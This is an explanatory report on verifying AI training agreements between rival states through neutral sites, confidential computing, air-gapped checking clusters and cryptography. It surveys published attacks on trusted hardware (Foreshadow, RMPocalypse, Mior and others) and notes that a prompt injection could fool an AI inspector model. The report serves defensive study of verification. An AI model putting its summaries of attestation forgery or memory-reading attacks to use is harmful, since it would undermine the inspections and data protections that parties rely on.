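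States could also move some of their AI training to neutral sites. The records would then never have to leave the building for inspection, and a state that abandoned the agreement would risk losing the computers it had placed there. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could reassure each other by gradually increasing, in step, the share of their computing power kept at such sites.

### From training run to verdict

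The neutral site is half of a larger scheme that Harack and colleagues call verifiable confidential computing. In the ideal version, nobody else can tell what a developer computed, but the developer can later prove exactly and completely what it did. The proof must be complete in the running example because the developer has to show that it never trained on the prohibited dataset. Proof of one permitted training run would not rule out a second, prohibited one.

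The proposed approximation uses two data centres. Applied to the training records, it would run as follows:

1. Both parties inspect the developer's data centre and the neutral one, and agree on what hardware each contains.
2. They set up a digital perimeter around each site, so that data cannot cross the boundary unnoticed.
3. While the developer trains its model, equipment inside its data centre produces commitments to the data and code involved and sends them to the inspecting party.
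4. The developer sends its records to the neutral site in encrypted form, and the inspecting party sends its secret tests in the same way.
5. Inside a TEE at the neutral site, the inspector decrypts the records and checks them against the commitments. If they match, it applies the tests.
6. Both parties learn the verdict.
7. The neutral site deletes the records and the tests in a way that both parties can verify.

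The third step ties the records to real activity in one of two ways. The developer's chips can use their own confidential computing features to attest the code and commit to its inputs and outputs. Alternatively, network equipment can hash the data that passes between groups of machines. A developer could do both, so that someone who defeated one method would still have to defeat the other.

Only the neutral site strictly needs confidential computing. A developer could therefore train on older chips that lack the feature, as long as the network equipment produced the commitments. The parties would also have far fewer confidential processors to examine and guard.

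If machines at the developer's site encrypt the traffic between them, the inspector needs the traffic key in order to match the recorded data with the commitments. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that the machines generate a separate key for each job. Revealing a chip's built-in key, even inside the neutral site, would weaken the protection that the developer depends on.

The scheme has limits even if all the hardware works. The parties must express every rule as a check on digital data, though the check can be complex and can include an AI model that reads documents. The scheme alone cannot verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model with that access can bring data in or send it out. A training run in which the model browses the live web would be a hard case.

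When the inspector returns "undetermined", the parties could send a human assessor into the neutral site. The assessor would work with whatever access the developer had approved and report one bit, compliant or not. Harack and colleagues mention signals as simple as a flag visible from far outside the building. An assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, so the developer might insist that the assessor not work for any government or leading AI company for some years afterwards. The most extreme option, several years of living and working in isolation, seems unworkable to Harack and colleagues in most cases.

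### What joint custody involves

Custody starts with inspectors from both sides comparing the building's rooms, machines and cables with an agreed design, as inspectors did under nuclear arms control treaties. They return at random times, when a party demands a check, and when hardware needs to be replaced or rearranged. AI chips fail often, so replacements alone could require regular visits.

Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine the tens of billions of transistors in a finished advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. Both parties can confirm that a server contains the expected parts, but they still have to trust the manufacturer about what is inside the processor.

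Tamper-evident enclosures make interference after the inspection visible. Apple already does something similar for its private AI service. Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises* quotes Apple as saying that it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) has also published a report on its controls for setting up these servers, covering the year to April 2026. In a jointly guarded facility, each party would want its own staff to take the images and apply a seal that the other could not replace.

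Sensors then monitor the sealed machines. Harack and colleagues list ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. The sensors have to detect tampering without revealing the computation. This is difficult because measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when the GPU is in confidential mode. Harack and colleagues consider aggregated power readings much safer, so the parties would have to agree on how detailed each measurement may be.

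*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed model for controlling entry. The draft covers sites meant to withstand an operation by about 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The protected area must have two authorised people present at all times and, where safety codes permit, no windows. Everyone enters through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. Motion sensors cover the interior, metal shielding blocks radio signals, and filters on the power lines stop information from leaking through the electricity supply. The draft assumes one owner, whose security officer approves the site, but two rivals could adapt its two-person rule by requiring one person from each side.

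The parties must also make sure that the attested machine is the one in the guarded room. Rezabek and colleagues point out that an attestation report contains no evidence of where the chip is. A dishonest operator could pass the request to a machine elsewhere that it is free to probe, and return that machine's report. Their solution adds a second report from a security module that records how the host computer started and has a certificate from the data centre's owner. They built a version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. At a jointly guarded site, inspectors could also record each processor's unique identifier when they install it and reject reports from any other, so a signing key extracted from an identical server elsewhere would be useless.

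Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes one system in which outsiders could check chip attestations, tamper-evident cameras and access controls together. He says that much of the technology exists but that nobody has written the precise standards an agreement would have to refer to.

### The digital perimeter and double encryption

Guards and cameras do not stop data from leaving through a cable. Harack and colleagues describe four kinds of digital perimeter:

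- An air gap removes every connection to the outside. Couriers bring in encrypted data and deliver the decryption keys separately.
- Network verification records a commitment to everything that crosses the boundary, and can do the same for groups of machines inside it.
- A cryptographic boundary encrypts everything that leaves under keys from both parties.
- A combination of the second and third records all traffic and also makes any stolen copy unreadable.

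An air gap complicates joint custody because the parties need information from the site to monitor it. If the cameras send nothing out, people inside have to watch the footage, and someone then has to watch those people. If the cameras are connected to the outside, their signal could carry stolen data. Even a fully recorded connection can carry hidden messages, for example in the last digits of timestamps, which a checker might dismiss as noise.

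Double encryption matters most for what leaves the developer's data centre. Suppose that the parties want to inspect the finished model, m, before the developer can use it. Equipment at the boundary encrypts it with a key from the developer (D) and then with one from the inspecting party (I):

c = Encrypt_I(Encrypt_D(m))

Anyone may copy c, but decrypting it requires both parties' keys. For the inspection, each party sends its key only to the attested inspector at the neutral site. The inspector recovers m and tests it. If the verdict is "compliant", the inspecting party gives its key to the developer, which can decrypt its own copy of c. The inspecting party never receives the developer's key, so it never sees the model.

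Double encryption gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate, because the developer cannot use an expensive model until the inspection is over. It also lets the inspecting party block the use of a compliant model by withholding its key, so an agreement would need a deadline for releasing the key. The verdict should not be double-encrypted, because either side could then prevent the other from reading it.

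The second key gives no protection if the developer can make the equipment skip the encryption, or can send the model out by a route that bypasses the equipment.

### Whether anyone can build such a site

Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that meets their ideal. They accept that a state with strong cyber capabilities might find flaws in confidential computing that let it steal data or corrupt a verdict. In 2025 they wrote that no civilian AI data centre was thought to be robust against a serious attack by such a state. Joint monitoring makes security harder because the steady flow of information that reassures the parties also gives attackers more routes to try. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can build the neutral site, and they call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification.

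The estimated timelines are nevertheless short. A crash programme might make a few important data centres verifiable to a politically workable standard in about a year. A more robust system covering more computing power might take one to three years of intense effort. These estimates are rough, and nobody has yet built a facility of this kind.

Later work has made the neutral site look more achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for protecting trained AI models from the most advanced states, and concludes that builders could start now with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. It requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions would be inconvenient in a commercial data centre,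 but they suit inspection, which involves running one agreed program and releasing one short answer. The design does not settle the question of joint custody, however, because it is meant to protect models from outside attackers, not to satisfy two parties that suspect each other.

The developer's own data centre may be the harder of the two to secure. It has to hold enough machines for a large training run, and the developer will not want to rebuild it around an inspection. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that data centres now being built are not on track to be secure against advanced states. Thiergart and colleagues aim for their highest level of protection to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and some of the requirements take years of preparation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), in which the US standards agency NIST analyses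 the gaps, was still a first public draft in July 2026.

### Whether the guards make the TEE redundant

If both parties control the building, it may seem that an ordinary server would do. Harack and colleagues answer with a general argument for layers. If a cheat has probability p₁ of defeating one safeguard and p₂ of defeating another, and the two are independent, the probability of defeating both is

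p = p₁ × p₂

Multiplying their figures of 20% and 5% gives 1%, but this assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which is a demanding condition. If a single bribed technician could disable both, the probability could be as high as 5%, the lower of the two figures.

The formula also does not fit guards and TEEs well, because they mostly stop different attacks. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can extract secrets from confidential processors, so nearly all the protection against a physical attack comes from the guards. But guards cannot see a hacker who takes over the hypervisor through the network, or an administrator who copies memory while appearing to do routine maintenance. The TEE is designed to stop both. It also lets each party check which program is running without trusting the staff who loaded it.

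Security specialists already recommend using confidential hardware and guarded facilities together. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to be able to attest their software and resist tampering, even when the chips are in shielded and guarded rooms. Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, notes that a 2024 RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need either of the report's two highest levels of protection.

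The objection is stronger when the machine is simple. If the inspector runs on a computer with no network connection, and both parties have checked its parts and watched the software being loaded, few attacks remain for a TEE to stop. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* builds on that possibility with a design that also requires physical security but does not need a chip that both sides trust.

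## The case for simple machines and air gaps instead of shared trusted chips

An attestation is trustworthy only if the chip that signs it is, and in an inspection between rival states, at least one side will usually have reason to doubt the chip's maker. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* that the two sides should therefore not rely on the same complex chips. Each side would trust only processors from its own country, run the inspection on them, and compare its result with the other side's. The only parts both would have to trust are simple ones with no logic circuits, such as joined glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

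Cankaya plans for the hardest case, in which each government works with all the companies in its country and has the world's most advanced hacking capabilities. In that case, neither side is likely to believe that a commercial chip maker could resist a foreign government, let alone its own.

Inspecting the chips would not help much. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a backdoor by changing a chip's dopants, the impurities that determine how its transistors conduct. The altered chip has no extra circuits and the same layout, so even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal the change. An open chip design does not solve this, since the buyer still has to check whether the factory followed it.

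### Warhead inspections with a red and a green light

Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on the same problem since the late 1980s. A treaty on dismantling warheads might let inspectors check that a sealed container holds a weapon. Plutonium gives off characteristic radiation, so a detector could confirm its presence, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design. The researchers proposed an information barrier, a computer that reads the secret measurement and turns on a light to show only whether the object passed. In the running example, the training records and the verdict replace the radiation data and the light.

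The host, the country that owns the weapon, must be sure that the inspection device leaks nothing, and the inspecting country must be sure that the device has no hidden switch that lets the host force a pass (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*).

Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov built one such system, the AVNG, under a contract with American laboratories. It measured the neutrons and gamma rays coming from a sealed canister, and its lights showed whether the canister held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes a three-day trial in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, kept in touch by telephone,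 and watched each morning's work on video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the operators objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the recording. They also once chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next. The lights were right every time, and the system shut itself down when someone opened the door to the electronics while it was in secret mode.

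The AVNG also had an open mode for samples that were not secret, in which an external monitor showed the complete measurements. Correct results in open mode would prove little if the machine could still give false ones in secret mode. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the computer taking the measurements therefore had no information about which mode was on. A second computer had that information, but the link between them carried data only from the measuring computer to the second one. The parties to an AI inspection could likewise test the inspection software on invented training records with known answers, provided that the software received nothing that distinguished a test from a real inspection.

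American experts had helped to develop the specifications and knew the design well, but during the trial they were never in the same room as the machine. Thron and colleagues accept that such measures add confidence but generally will not make it absolute. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes Glaser on the underlying problem: a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings can make the light turn green whenever it likes.

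The United Kingdom and Norway tried to reduce this problem by designing a device together. Each country built a prototype to an agreed design (Hoibraten, 2011). Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners used no secret weapons data at any stage, and both could check every part of the design. The final version showed whether the proportion of plutonium-239 in a sample was above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in both a high-level programming language and assembly code to find out which version was easier to check.

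Even so, the two governments called the device a research tool and said that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. Convincing both sides that equipment was genuine, and then protecting it from tampering, had been elaborate and slow. The device also contained a modern commercial microcontroller, and the partners could not establish what the factory had put inside that chip by designing the device together.

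### A processor that people can inspect

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that nobody had demonstrated a viable information barrier after thirty years of work, and blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. They proposed using the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. The chip's limited computing power leaves little room for hidden functions, and its original makers could hardly have planted a backdoor to subvert a warhead inspection device that nobody had yet designed.

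They built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with two expansion cards of their own that connected it to a standard radiation detector. It records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes and sorts them by energy into twelve groups. It then compares the count in each group, Mᵢ, with the count from a trusted reference object, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A small result means the object matches the reference. Kütt and Glaser measured a matching object 150 times and an object with a weak additional source 150 times, and the two sets of results did not overlap. The program is about 4,000 bytes, so a person can read all of it.

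These tests used weak laboratory sources, with no plutonium or real warhead. The inspecting country would still have to establish that the chip was a genuine 6502, since manufacturers still produce them. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine chips with X-ray microscopes and compare them with the known circuit. The expansion cards also contained a commercial power module and a newer chip that digitised the signal, and both sides would have to check these parts.

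### Separating the heavy work from the checking

A 6502 can compare twelve numbers or two short verdicts, but it cannot run a language model. Cankaya therefore separates the heavy computation from the decision whether to accept the result. A fast commercial server, the executor, does the computation, and nobody has to trust it. Each side has its own instructor, a small device that tells the executor what to compute and checks the results. An instructor might use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, and it has to be simple enough for its owner to prove mathematically that its logic is correct.

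Suppose the records state that a certain model turned a certain input into a certain output. The inspecting party's instructor sends the model and the input to its executor but withholds the claimed output. The executor repeats the computation, and the instructor compares the two outputs. An executor sabotaged to cover for the developer would not have the claimed output, so it could pass only by doing the computation correctly. However, the developer supplies the model and the input and might be able to hide the claimed output in them for a sabotaged executor to find.

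Small checking devices of this kind have some precedent. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, an academic prototype in which a small device repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back the processor's output until the results match. The device needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

Rerunning a computation can test a claim that has one correct answer. But when the inspector reads a log to decide whether the developer trained on the prohibited dataset, there is no claimed output to compare with a rerun, so the design relies on several independent machines reaching the same verdict.

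Cankaya would install at least three small clusters of machines in the developer's data centre, each behind its own air gap. The developer's side, the inspecting party's side and a third party would each provide a cluster they trust. The inspecting party sends its request through a one-way optical link. The developer supplies the records, and each cluster checks them against hashes recorded earlier by devices on the data centre's network cables. Fibre splitters, in which two strands of glass touch so that light passes into both, give every cluster the same inputs. Each cluster runs the inspector, and nothing leaves unless all the verdicts agree.

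The developer also has to stop the inspecting party's equipment from hiding a message in the brightness or timing of the light that carries the verdict. The developer's equipment therefore converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the verdict on at a random or fixed time. The developer could change the verdict at this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the inspecting party's machine, which checks that the verdict is unchanged.

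In this arrangement, each party knows which program produced the verdict without a signed report from a chip, because its own machine ran that program and reached the same answer.

| What a party needs to know | With a TEE | With Cankaya's design |
|---|---|---|
| Which program ran | The chip signs a measurement of it | The party's own machine ran it, after checking that both sides had signed the code |
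| Whether the verdict is genuine | The hardware protects the computation, and an attestation covers the verdict | The party's own machine produced the same verdict |
| Whether anything else left the machine | Both sides have read the code that controls the output | Both sides watch the only outgoing link, and the air gap and guards close off other routes |
| Whether its secrets are safe from the other side | The chip encrypts memory | Air gaps, guards and wiping of memory afterwards |

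The inspecting party does not need to know what the developer's cluster ran. If the developer loads a doctored program that always answers "compliant", its cluster will disagree with the other two whenever they find a violation, and the disagreement will prompt an investigation. But the developer can still block a "violation" verdict, much as it could by cutting the power to a TEE. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate, partly because a deliberate fault can also pass one bit of secret information to the other side.

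Comparing the machines' answers catches sabotaged or faulty hardware, but it cannot correct a weakness in the inspection program. The clusters must all run the same agreed program for their answers to match, so a prompt injection that fools one copy of the AI model will fool them all.

The design also protects the developer's records better than it protects the inspecting party's secret tests. Every cluster receives the same inputs, so the tests would have to be readable on the developer's cluster. Only the air gap, the guards and memory wiping would keep the developer from retrieving them. The developer may also monitor the incoming link, so the inspecting party would have to encrypt its tests before sending them. A TEE that works as intended would protect the tests better.

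### Cryptography instead of a trusted machine

Cryptographic methods can remove the need for a shared trusted machine, because their privacy depends on mathematics. Three could apply to an inspection, and each gives a different guarantee.

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private inputs without revealing anything beyond that result. In the running example, the developer and the inspecting party could both keep their data secret and both learn the verdict. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses this method to run language models on two servers with one GPU each. Its tests used inputs of 128 tokens, and it measures both the data exchanged between the servers and the keys prepared for each run in gigabytes. Its security proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. That assumption fits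 poorly when two rivals suspect each other of cheating, and protocols that withstand active cheating generally need more computation and communication.

With homomorphic encryption, the developer could send encrypted records to the inspecting party, which would run its secret tests without decrypting the records and get an encrypted verdict. Only the developer could decrypt that verdict, so the parties would need another way to stop the developer from lying about it. The developer would also need proof that the inspecting party had run the agreed tests and computed nothing else from the records.

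Homomorphic encryption is still very slow. *MOAI* (2026) reports that running the language model BERT under encryption takes 2.36 minutes on a GPU, or 9.6 minutes on an ordinary processor, for each input of up to 128 tokens. These figures are averages over a batch of 256 inputs, so the whole batch took the GPU about ten hours. At that rate, one GPU would need almost 13 days to process a million tokens of training records. BERT, which has about 110 million parameters and classifies text but does not write it, is also far too small to analyze those records well.

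Larger models can now run under this kind of encryption, though only on short texts. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100 with an input of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. *Cerium* (2025) ran the same model with the same input length on up to eight GPUs. Its developers tested accuracy with multiple-choice questions because the token limit ruled out the standard benchmarks.

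In the zero-knowledge proofs that Cankaya describes, the developer proves, without revealing its secret data w, that

C(x, w) = y

where C is the agreed computation, x is any public input and y is the public result. In the example, w would be the training records, C the inspector and y the verdict. The developer does all the work on its own machines, so no one else's equipment ever handles the records. But this means that the developer has to know everything that goes into the computation, including the inspecting party's tests. A zero-knowledge proof alone could therefore not keep those tests secret.

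Cankaya estimates how much computing time such proofs need from the results of zkLLM, a 2024 system. One A100 GPU took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, which allows about 108 proofs a day. At that rate, one GPU would need about four and a half days to cover a million tokens. Proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so each proof should take about ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, though that extends the trend far beyond the models tested. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day for a 13-billion-parameter model.

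Such proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point arithmetic and round their results at each step. The proof therefore covers a close approximation of what the chip computed. Reproducing the rounding exactly inside a proof remains an open problem. Cankaya's second plan is to replace the air-gapped clusters with zero-knowledge proofs if the technology matures.

Duddu and He cite hundreds of seconds per token for cryptographic methods. Even at 100 seconds per token, an inspector that wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would take about 14 hours. Cryptographic speeds vary widely by method and model, but confidential GPUs are far faster. Cryptography is more practical for small, exact tasks, such as checking whether a file's hash appears on a prohibited list.

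### What the simple machines cost

Cankaya's air-gapped clusters can run much larger models than cryptographic methods can, because their executors are ordinary AI servers. But each cluster needs enough hardware to run the whole model. Pour Demain's test of a 744-billion-parameter model used eight H200 GPUs, so three clusters would need about 24 such chips. The clusters should also use chips from different suppliers and share as little software as possible, since a common flaw could corrupt every cluster's verdict in the same way. Few companies make chips that can run models of this size, so three independent sets will be hard to find.

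Machines with different chips also have to produce exactly the same output, although they may add numbers in a different order and round differently. A small difference could change the verdict in a borderline case. Cankaya has shown, on a model with 4 billion parameters, that software can reproduce one chip's rounding on another. The software is slow because it was only meant to demonstrate the idea, but Cankaya argues that a slow check can still be useful because the clusters have no customers waiting for answers and need to check only a random sample of the developer's records.

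Staff may cost more than the machines because this design, like a jointly held TEE, needs constant guarding. The developer may insist that the inspecting party's team include people from different backgrounds who watch one another. If no confidential data may leave the building, each data centre would also need its own set of clusters. A shared site, possibly in a neutral country, would avoid this, but the developer would then have to send encrypted records to it.

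The inspecting party's programmable machines would work directly on some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. Cankaya replies that the clusters might fill only three server racks, and that guarding three racks with extreme care is much easier than guarding a whole data centre. Cankaya wants the complete system, including the equipment that records network traffic, to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should also be possible to install within weeks or months from parts already on sale. These are goals, as nobody has built the system yet.

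A further argument for the design is that a cheat has to avoid discovery every time. In Cankaya's account, a state that wants to keep its cheating secret will not try if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Defenders can therefore add imperfect safeguards until trying to defeat them is no longer worthwhile. A state could practise on copies of the equipment, as it could with a TEE, but during the real inspection it would have to defeat all the safeguards at once.

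Readers who commented on the online version of the proposal questioned this reasoning. If an inspector that includes an AI model often reports violations where there are none, the inspecting party may learn to ignore its alarms. A developer who cheats then risks less, because a real violation looks like another false alarm. Cankaya wants the parties to study typical false alarms before they rely on the system, and to agree on steps for investigating each alarm until they can tell whether error or cheating caused it. The proposal does not say what those steps would be. False alarms would cause the same problem for an inspector in a TEE.

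Another commenter objected that an exact rerun requires every piece of software in the data centre to behave identically each time. Cankaya answered that this is already normal when a finished model produces text, citing the inference code of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. The commenter accepted this for finished models but maintained that training is harder, because each step depends on all the steps before it. Cankaya also treats training as a separate problem, and suggests starting with finished models and auditing them after training until methods for checking training are ready.

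This limits what the design could do in the running example, where the rule concerns training. The clusters could already run an inspector that reads file lists, data samples and logs, but they could not yet rerun the training to confirm that those records describe how the developer really made its model.

The parties would also have to settle how to install each side's machines, supply them with electricity, and load code and instructions into them without creating a new route for an attack. Cankaya lists all three as open questions. Loading code and instructions is especially awkward because some device has to send the first signal into the fibre before a splitter can copy it to all the clusters, and one of the parties has to provide that device.

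## Can an operator who controls the software break in?

The case for inspecting training records on commercial hardware assumes that software attacks are bugs that chip makers will find and fix. Cankaya's design instead assumes that a capable government will always find a way into a complex chip. Published attacks provide some evidence on both assumptions. In a software-only attack, the operator controls the hypervisor, and sometimes also the start-up firmware (the BIOS), but doesn't open the server or attach a probe. A confidential virtual machine should not need to trust either the hypervisor or the BIOS.

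### Early attacks on Intel's enclaves

In August 2018, an attack called Foreshadow read secrets out of Intel's SGX enclaves using ordinary software. Intel's processors executed instructions before they had finished checking permissions, which briefly exposed enclave data in the fastest cache. The attack also obtained keys that sign SGX attestation reports, so an attacker could have vouched for an enclave that did not exist. Intel issued new microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) that clears the cache when an enclave stops running, gave updated machines new attestation keys, and removed the flaw from later chips.

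The Plundervolt attack followed in December 2019. Intel's processors let privileged software adjust their voltage to save power. Researchers lowered the voltage enough to cause arithmetic errors inside an enclave, then worked out encryption keys from the wrong results. Intel's update let owners switch off the voltage control, and attestation could show a remote party whether they had. Both flaws got a specific fix that customers could check for remotely, and supporters of commercial hardware expect that pattern to continue.

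### Breaking AMD's protection while it starts up

SEV-SNP depends on the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. The table sits in ordinary memory and its own entries protect it, so it is vulnerable until the AMD Secure Processor has filled it in. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) found a short gap in this process during which a hypervisor could compromise the whole table by overwriting 8 bytes of it. This let them forge attestation values, switch on debugging, and read and write the protected machine's memory.

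The debugging feature would let an operator break into an inspection, because when it is on, the Secure Processor decrypts a virtual machine's memory for the hypervisor on request. In the running example, both parties would release their keys only after checking that the attestation report shows debugging is off. A hypervisor that could turn debugging on afterwards could copy the training records and the secret tests, or alter the verdict. Neither party would notice, because the report was accurate when the chip signed it. If the operator could forge a measurement, it could instead launch its own program under the genuine inspector's identity, and both parties would send their keys to that program.

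In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four more attacks with similar results. These attacks exploited the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between its cores, memory and devices. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used a modified BIOS to change the routing on this network, so some of the Secure Processor's writes never reached memory and the table started out incomplete. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) needed only the hypervisor. It diverted writes from the Secure Processor, which has the highest privileges on the chip, into the chip's own control registers, where they turned off a check that keeps devices out of protected memory. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the Secure Processor bypass the caches, so it worked from out-of-date data.

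The fourth attack, Mior, became public in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team redirected the Secure Processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the team controlled. Start-up finished without errors, although part of the real table was still blank. The team believes this happened because the Secure Processor checks the values by reading them back, and the card could return them. The team then switched on debugging in a virtual machine that prohibited it, and read and wrote the machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, whose attestation reports then described the harmless program. *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, classes this as a software-only attack, although the server must contain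 a suitable device. A server that runs large AI models will usually have several graphics cards.

Two other attacks exploited shortcuts inside the processor cores. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues altered the stack pointer inside a running confidential virtual machine. The stack pointer tells a program where to find its working data. An operator could use such interference to corrupt the inspector's data or make the inspector skip a test.

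Skyfall, published in the same week as Mior, lets an attacker read data but not change it. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to the way AMD processors guess where data sits in the cache before they have fully checked the address. When a hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of its saved state stays in the cache, and the hypervisor can recover it. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key this way, but they had modified the test machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could use an existing tool to advance the machine step by step to the same point.

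The table below compares the seven attacks. Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are successive generations of AMD processors. AMD calls their main server versions Milan, Genoa and Turin.

| Attack and date of publication | What the operator must control | What it defeats | Chips | Result | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | Hypervisor | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Zen 3 to 5 affected | One 8-byte write compromises the table | Fixes in October 2025 |
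| StackWarp, January 2026 | Hypervisor | Integrity | Zen 1 to 5 affected | Predictable changes to the stack pointer | Microcode in 2025, more firmware planned for April 2026 |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Tested on Zen 5 | 100% success | Firmware from 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| BREAKFAST, May 2026 | Hypervisor | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Tested on Zen 4 and 5 | 100% success in 1 to 25 milliseconds | Accepted as a flaw, bulletin in May 2026 |
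| Staleus, June 2026 | Hypervisor | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Tested on Zen 4 and 5 | 100% success | Accepted as a flaw, firmware fixes |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Tested on one Zen 5 chip | 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts | Secure Processor firmware dated 12 August, platform firmware due in December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | Secrecy | Tested on AMD server chips | Disk key recovered from a modified test machine | Microcode dated 12 August, platform firmware due in November |

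The success rate for Fabricked comes from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, and the dates of the StackWarp fixes come from OffSeq's *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*.

Researchers obtained all of these results in the laboratory, on machines they controlled. That setting is realistic for an inspection, because an operator also controls its own server and can prepare it for weeks. AMD's severity scores are a less suitable guide. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrative privileges, which an inspection's operator has from the start. The score also counts no loss of secrecy, although Schlüter and colleagues read the victim's memory. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives Staleus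 4.0 and describes it as dependent on precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report that it always works.

The attacks most weaken the proposal to let one party, or a cloud company under its influence, run the server. In a jointly guarded facility, both parties could inspect the BIOS and the hypervisor, install them together and prevent later changes. An outsider would then have to take over that software before trying any of these attacks.

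### How far patches help

AMD has fixed these flaws or announced dates for the fixes, and it publishes the firmware version to look for in an attestation report. For Fabricked on Zen 5 server chips, the version must be 5 or higher, and an inspecting party can withhold its key from a machine that reports a lower version. An operator that kept the old firmware could forge the inspector's measurement but not the firmware version, because the chip derives a different signing key for each version. An inspecting party that checks the version can therefore protect itself against a flaw once a fix exists.

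It cannot do so before then. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, about three months before the first fixed firmware. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BREAKFAST on 26 September 2025 and agreed to keep it secret until 12 May 2026. A government that found either flaw first could have kept using it, since it would have had no reason to tell AMD. Published attacks are therefore weak evidence of how many working attacks exist at any one time.

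Fixes also take time to reach a server. AMD sends platform firmware to server makers, and each maker then issues its own BIOS update. Other fixes must be installed inside the virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers had to patch their own operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines. The inspector's measurement covers its operating system, so such a patch changes the value that both parties expect. They would have to review and rebuild the software before the next inspection. An agreement should therefore specify how quickly one side must accept a security update the other requests, or a dispute about a patch could delay inspections indefinitely.

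Giersfeld and colleagues argue that AMD's problems go beyond individual bugs. They identify three weaknesses behind BREAKFAST: the Secure Processor uses its highest privileges even for tasks that don't need them, the hypervisor can move the addresses of devices inside the chip so that they overlap with ordinary memory, and the network then sends the Secure Processor's data to the device. They regard fixes for individual attacks as a stopgap and propose changes to the design. Mior supports their argument by describing a separate flaw with a similar effect, which was exploitable both with and without the Fabricked fix.

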